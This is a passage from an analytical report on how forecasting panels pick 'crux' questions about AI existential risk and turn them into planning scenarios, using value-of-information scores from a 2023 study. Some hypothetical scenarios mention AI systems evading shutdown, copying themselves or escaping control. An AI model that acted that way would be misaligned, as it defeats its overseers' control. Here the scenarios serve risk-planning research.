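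Rosenberg and colleagues did something similar within each group, using absolute VOI and keeping the group size at 11. In the concerned group, the alignment researcher question stayed near the top in almost every sample. In the skeptical group, the superforecaster question ranked above any given other question in about three-quarters of samples, but much of the order further down was noise. So the alignment researcher question's lead on mostly concerned panels is probably more reliable than the order of questions on mostly skeptical panels.

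### Why respected peers are a signal and not a cause

Two of the three leading questions are about whether other people will change their minds. A planner can't build a useful scenario on "superforecasters become worried", because their worry would not itself make AI dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated such worry, like the other cruxes, as evidence about the world in 2030, and that each group trusted its own kind of expert to judge that evidence. One skeptic said the alignment researchers' reasoning seemed very different from his own, so a change in their views might not affect his.

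For the concerned group, an accepted solution to alignment scored 1.51%, well below the 2.43% for the researchers' opinions. This is surprising if peers' opinions matter only as evidence, because learning why they changed must then be worth at least as much as learning that they changed. The gap is probably there because many different discoveries could reassure the researchers, and a question about their opinions covers all of them, so the planner still has to find out which discoveries those are.

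The study gives fairly good clues about the skeptics. They generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as the one in the evaluation question. Other demonstrations on the list were an AI system that autonomously swings an election and two increasingly destructive AI disasters within three years.

The concerned group is harder to interpret. Six of its 11 members lowered their forecasts over the two months of the study, and three of the six gave the response of governments and the public to AI risk as a reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%. But the group had expected to learn little from questions about specific policies, which had median scores of about 0.4% of the maximum. Its members might expect technical progress to make alignment researchers less worried. A planner who assumed that only a technical breakthrough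 could reassure the group would miss this other cause.

Organisers can ask panelists what they imagine their peers have learned, then turn the answers into observable events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Those triggers concern capability, and panels like these would also need triggers for safety, such as a method that makes models reliably obey a rule even when experts try to trick them into breaking it.

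### Three panels and their scenarios

The table ranks cruxes by average percent of maximum for three hypothetical panels of 20 people, with two, six and 15 concerned members. Where a question is about people's opinions, the axis in the last column instead uses the events most likely to change those opinions. The question about superforecasters' opinions shares an axis with the evaluation question, because demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would do most to change the superforecasters' minds and the evaluation question already covers such demonstrations.

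| Concerned members | Top three questions | Two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | Superforecasters (1.08%), evaluation (0.95%), lethal technology (0.41%) | Whether AI can escape control; whether technology that could kill everyone is within reach |
| 6 of 20 | Evaluation (1.04%), superforecasters (0.93%), alignment researchers (0.73%) | Whether AI can escape control; whether alignment methods work |
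| 15 of 20 | Alignment researchers (1.82%), war (1.53%), evaluation (1.24%) | Whether alignment methods work; whether major powers go to war |

The mostly skeptical panel would lead to scenarios about the means of destruction. In one, AI systems evade shutdown and copy themselves but can't get hold of anything that could kill more than a small part of humanity, so governments face an expensive clean-up. In another, AI stays under control but engineered pathogens become much easier to make, and the main danger is people who misuse AI. Of the other two scenarios, one has both dangers and the other has neither. Officials using this set would probably think a lot about biosecurity and incident response.

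With six concerned members, the planner would keep the axis about control and replace the one about lethal technology with one about progress on alignment. One scenario could describe models that can escape but reliably don't try, and another, models that escape because training failed to remove the motive. A third, in which alignment fails but AI can't yet escape, would raise the question of how long developers should wait before building more capable systems. These scenarios would be more useful to a regulator deciding what to require of AI companies.

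The mostly concerned panel would lead to a more geopolitical set of scenarios. In the most awkward one, researchers have good alignment methods, but countries at war don't take the time to use them. In another, peace gives governments a chance to cooperate, but nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. Neither axis covers whether AI has shown that it can escape control, so the planner would have to assume the same answer in every scenario or add a third axis.

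The first two panels rank the same two questions highest, but in a different order. Their scenarios differ only because the planner merged two overlapping cruxes and took the next one on the list. Another planner might decide that the alignment researchers would respond mainly to regulation, and draw an axis about government action from the same scores. The organisers therefore have considerable influence after the panel has finished, when they translate the cruxes into scenario dimensions.

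If the planner had averaged absolute VOI instead, all three panels would have had the same top three as the mostly concerned panel. Replacing 13 of the 20 members would then not have changed the axes.

### Growth as a test case

Economic growth seems at first to be a crux for economists but not for specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the answer had no value for the median member of either group. In the 2026 economists' study, growth was among the main outcomes.

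But the two studies used growth for different purposes. The economists were forecasting growth itself, which made it their ultimate question. The participants in the 2023 study were asked what they could infer from growth about an existential catastrophe. An economist could think growth extremely important and still agree that 4% growth is weak evidence about whether humanity will survive.

Someone can also be very worried about extinction and learn nothing from growth figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes five scenarios that differ in their effect on growth. One follows the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Anyone with that view would have no reason to change their forecast after several years of ordinary growth.

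The date and the threshold also made a large difference. The 2023 study also included a question on whether, by 2070, world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year. For the concerned group, this was the best question in the study, at 8.93% of the maximum. The skeptics' median was 0.02%. If the planner allowed this question onto the list, it would rank first on any panel with more than about 12% concerned members. At most mixes, then, a decision about dates would change the leading crux without any change in the panel.

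Even then, a planner could not write the scenario from the VOI score alone, because VOI counts movement in either direction. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried after such growth, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Some of those who would be reassured thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI. Other participants thought it would mean AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. A planner who used growth as an axis would therefore need another axis for whether people remain in control.

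The panels may still differ in how surprising they would find 4% growth. Many participants in the 2023 study thought it would not be very surprising. The economists might have disagreed, since their median forecast of growth up to 2030 was 2.5%, or 3.3% with rapid AI progress. Asking economists how 4% growth would change their forecast of catastrophe would show whether this difference matters.

### Other explanations for different cruxes

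The cases in the table differ in several ways besides the professions involved, and any of these could change the leading cruxes.

| Case | Ultimate question | Dates of the candidate cruxes | Who wrote the list | Selection by opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 2030, with one for 2070 | Participants and researchers | Yes |
| Conditional trees | Extinction by 2100 | Mostly 2030 to 2070 | Mainly experts, through interviews | Raters were sceptical superforecasters or concerned experts |
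| Economists' study | Growth, employment and other economic outcomes up to 2050 | 2030 | Researchers | No |
| British government scenarios | None | 2030 | Officials and invited experts | Unknown |

Changing the ultimate question could remove much of the problem with pooling. Participants in the 2023 study also forecast whether, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. At those medians, the maximum VOI is 0.292 for the concerned group and 0.265 for the skeptics, a difference of about 10% instead of a factor of 71. The groups might still have different cruxes, but the skeptics' answers would count in an average of absolute VOI.

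Question wording is another rival explanation. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet neither group's median member would have learned anything from a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce. The evaluation question, which covered the same idea but asked about abilities in realistic conditions, did much better. A poorly written question could make a panel appear uninterested in its subject.

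The procedure can change even the direction of an answer. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant would have raised the chance of catastrophe to 37% after two escalating AI disasters. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Some of this change may come from differences in who answered, but a planner comparing two panels could easily mistake the effect of thinking time for that of expertise.

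Groups can also rank the same question differently because they disagree about its probability. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux. The evaluation question rose from eighth place to second, because the concerned group gave it a 25% chance and the skeptics gave it 1%. But the VOI of the alignment researcher question remained zero, and war stayed low on the list. If the two groups had agreed about what will happen by 2030, they would therefore have shared one more crux, but their lists would still have differed.

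The 2023 study and the conditional trees project provide the best evidence that the panel matters, but neither can separate the effect of profession from that of opinion. In the reweighting example, w is the share of people who are worried about AI, and a planner can change it while keeping the same professions on the panel. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, but Christiano's assumption about who responds would reduce that share to about 26%. If everyone above 10% had the concerned group's cruxes and everyone else had the skeptics', this correction alone would change the leading question from the one about alignment researchers to the one about evaluation. People between 1% and 10% may well have other cruxes, so the example shows only that profession is a poor guide to w.

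### Remedies and what they cost

Reporting the rankings by group is the easiest improvement, because organisers already have the data. They should publish the probabilities and conditional forecasts as well as the scores, so that planners can see whether groups disagree about what will happen or about what it would mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly says that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. But rankings from small groups are unreliable, and reporting on a group of only two economists might reveal who said what.

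Group rankings can still hide disagreement inside a group. The median skeptic's own best question was worth 9.53% of the maximum, but the best question for the skeptics as a group had a median value of only 1.15%. Many skeptics had a strong crux that most of the others didn't share. Organisers could add a column showing how many people put each question first.

Taking the union of the groups' top cruxes keeps a minority's questions that could be lost in an average, but it makes the list too long for a planner to use. The published top fives in the 2023 study contain nine different questions, counting the two versions of the evaluation question once, and nine yes-or-no questions make 512 combinations. A union of the top three by percent of maximum has five questions and 32 combinations, and GO-Science had to narrow down that same number of combinations in 2023. The union is probably more useful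 as a list of events to monitor, from which the planner picks two or three axes and explains the choice.

Having every group propose questions and rate all of them would address the largest gap in the evidence, but it would take a lot of time. At ten minutes each, rating all of the 2023 study's 250 or so ideas would take each participant about 42 hours, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the entire project. If 22 people each rated a random 50 ideas, each person would spend about eight hours, but each idea would have only four or five raters. Organisers could then discard the ideas that none of their raters found informative and ask everyone to rate the rest.

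Resampling takes little work once the individual forecasts exist. A planner can use it to see when an axis depends on two or three people, and organisers could run it before they choose the final questions, while they still have time to recruit more members. But it only reshuffles the people who took part, so resampling a panel with no economists can't show what economists would have proposed.

Organisers with a small budget should therefore start with group rankings and resampling, and spend any money left on recruiting a wider range of people to propose questions.
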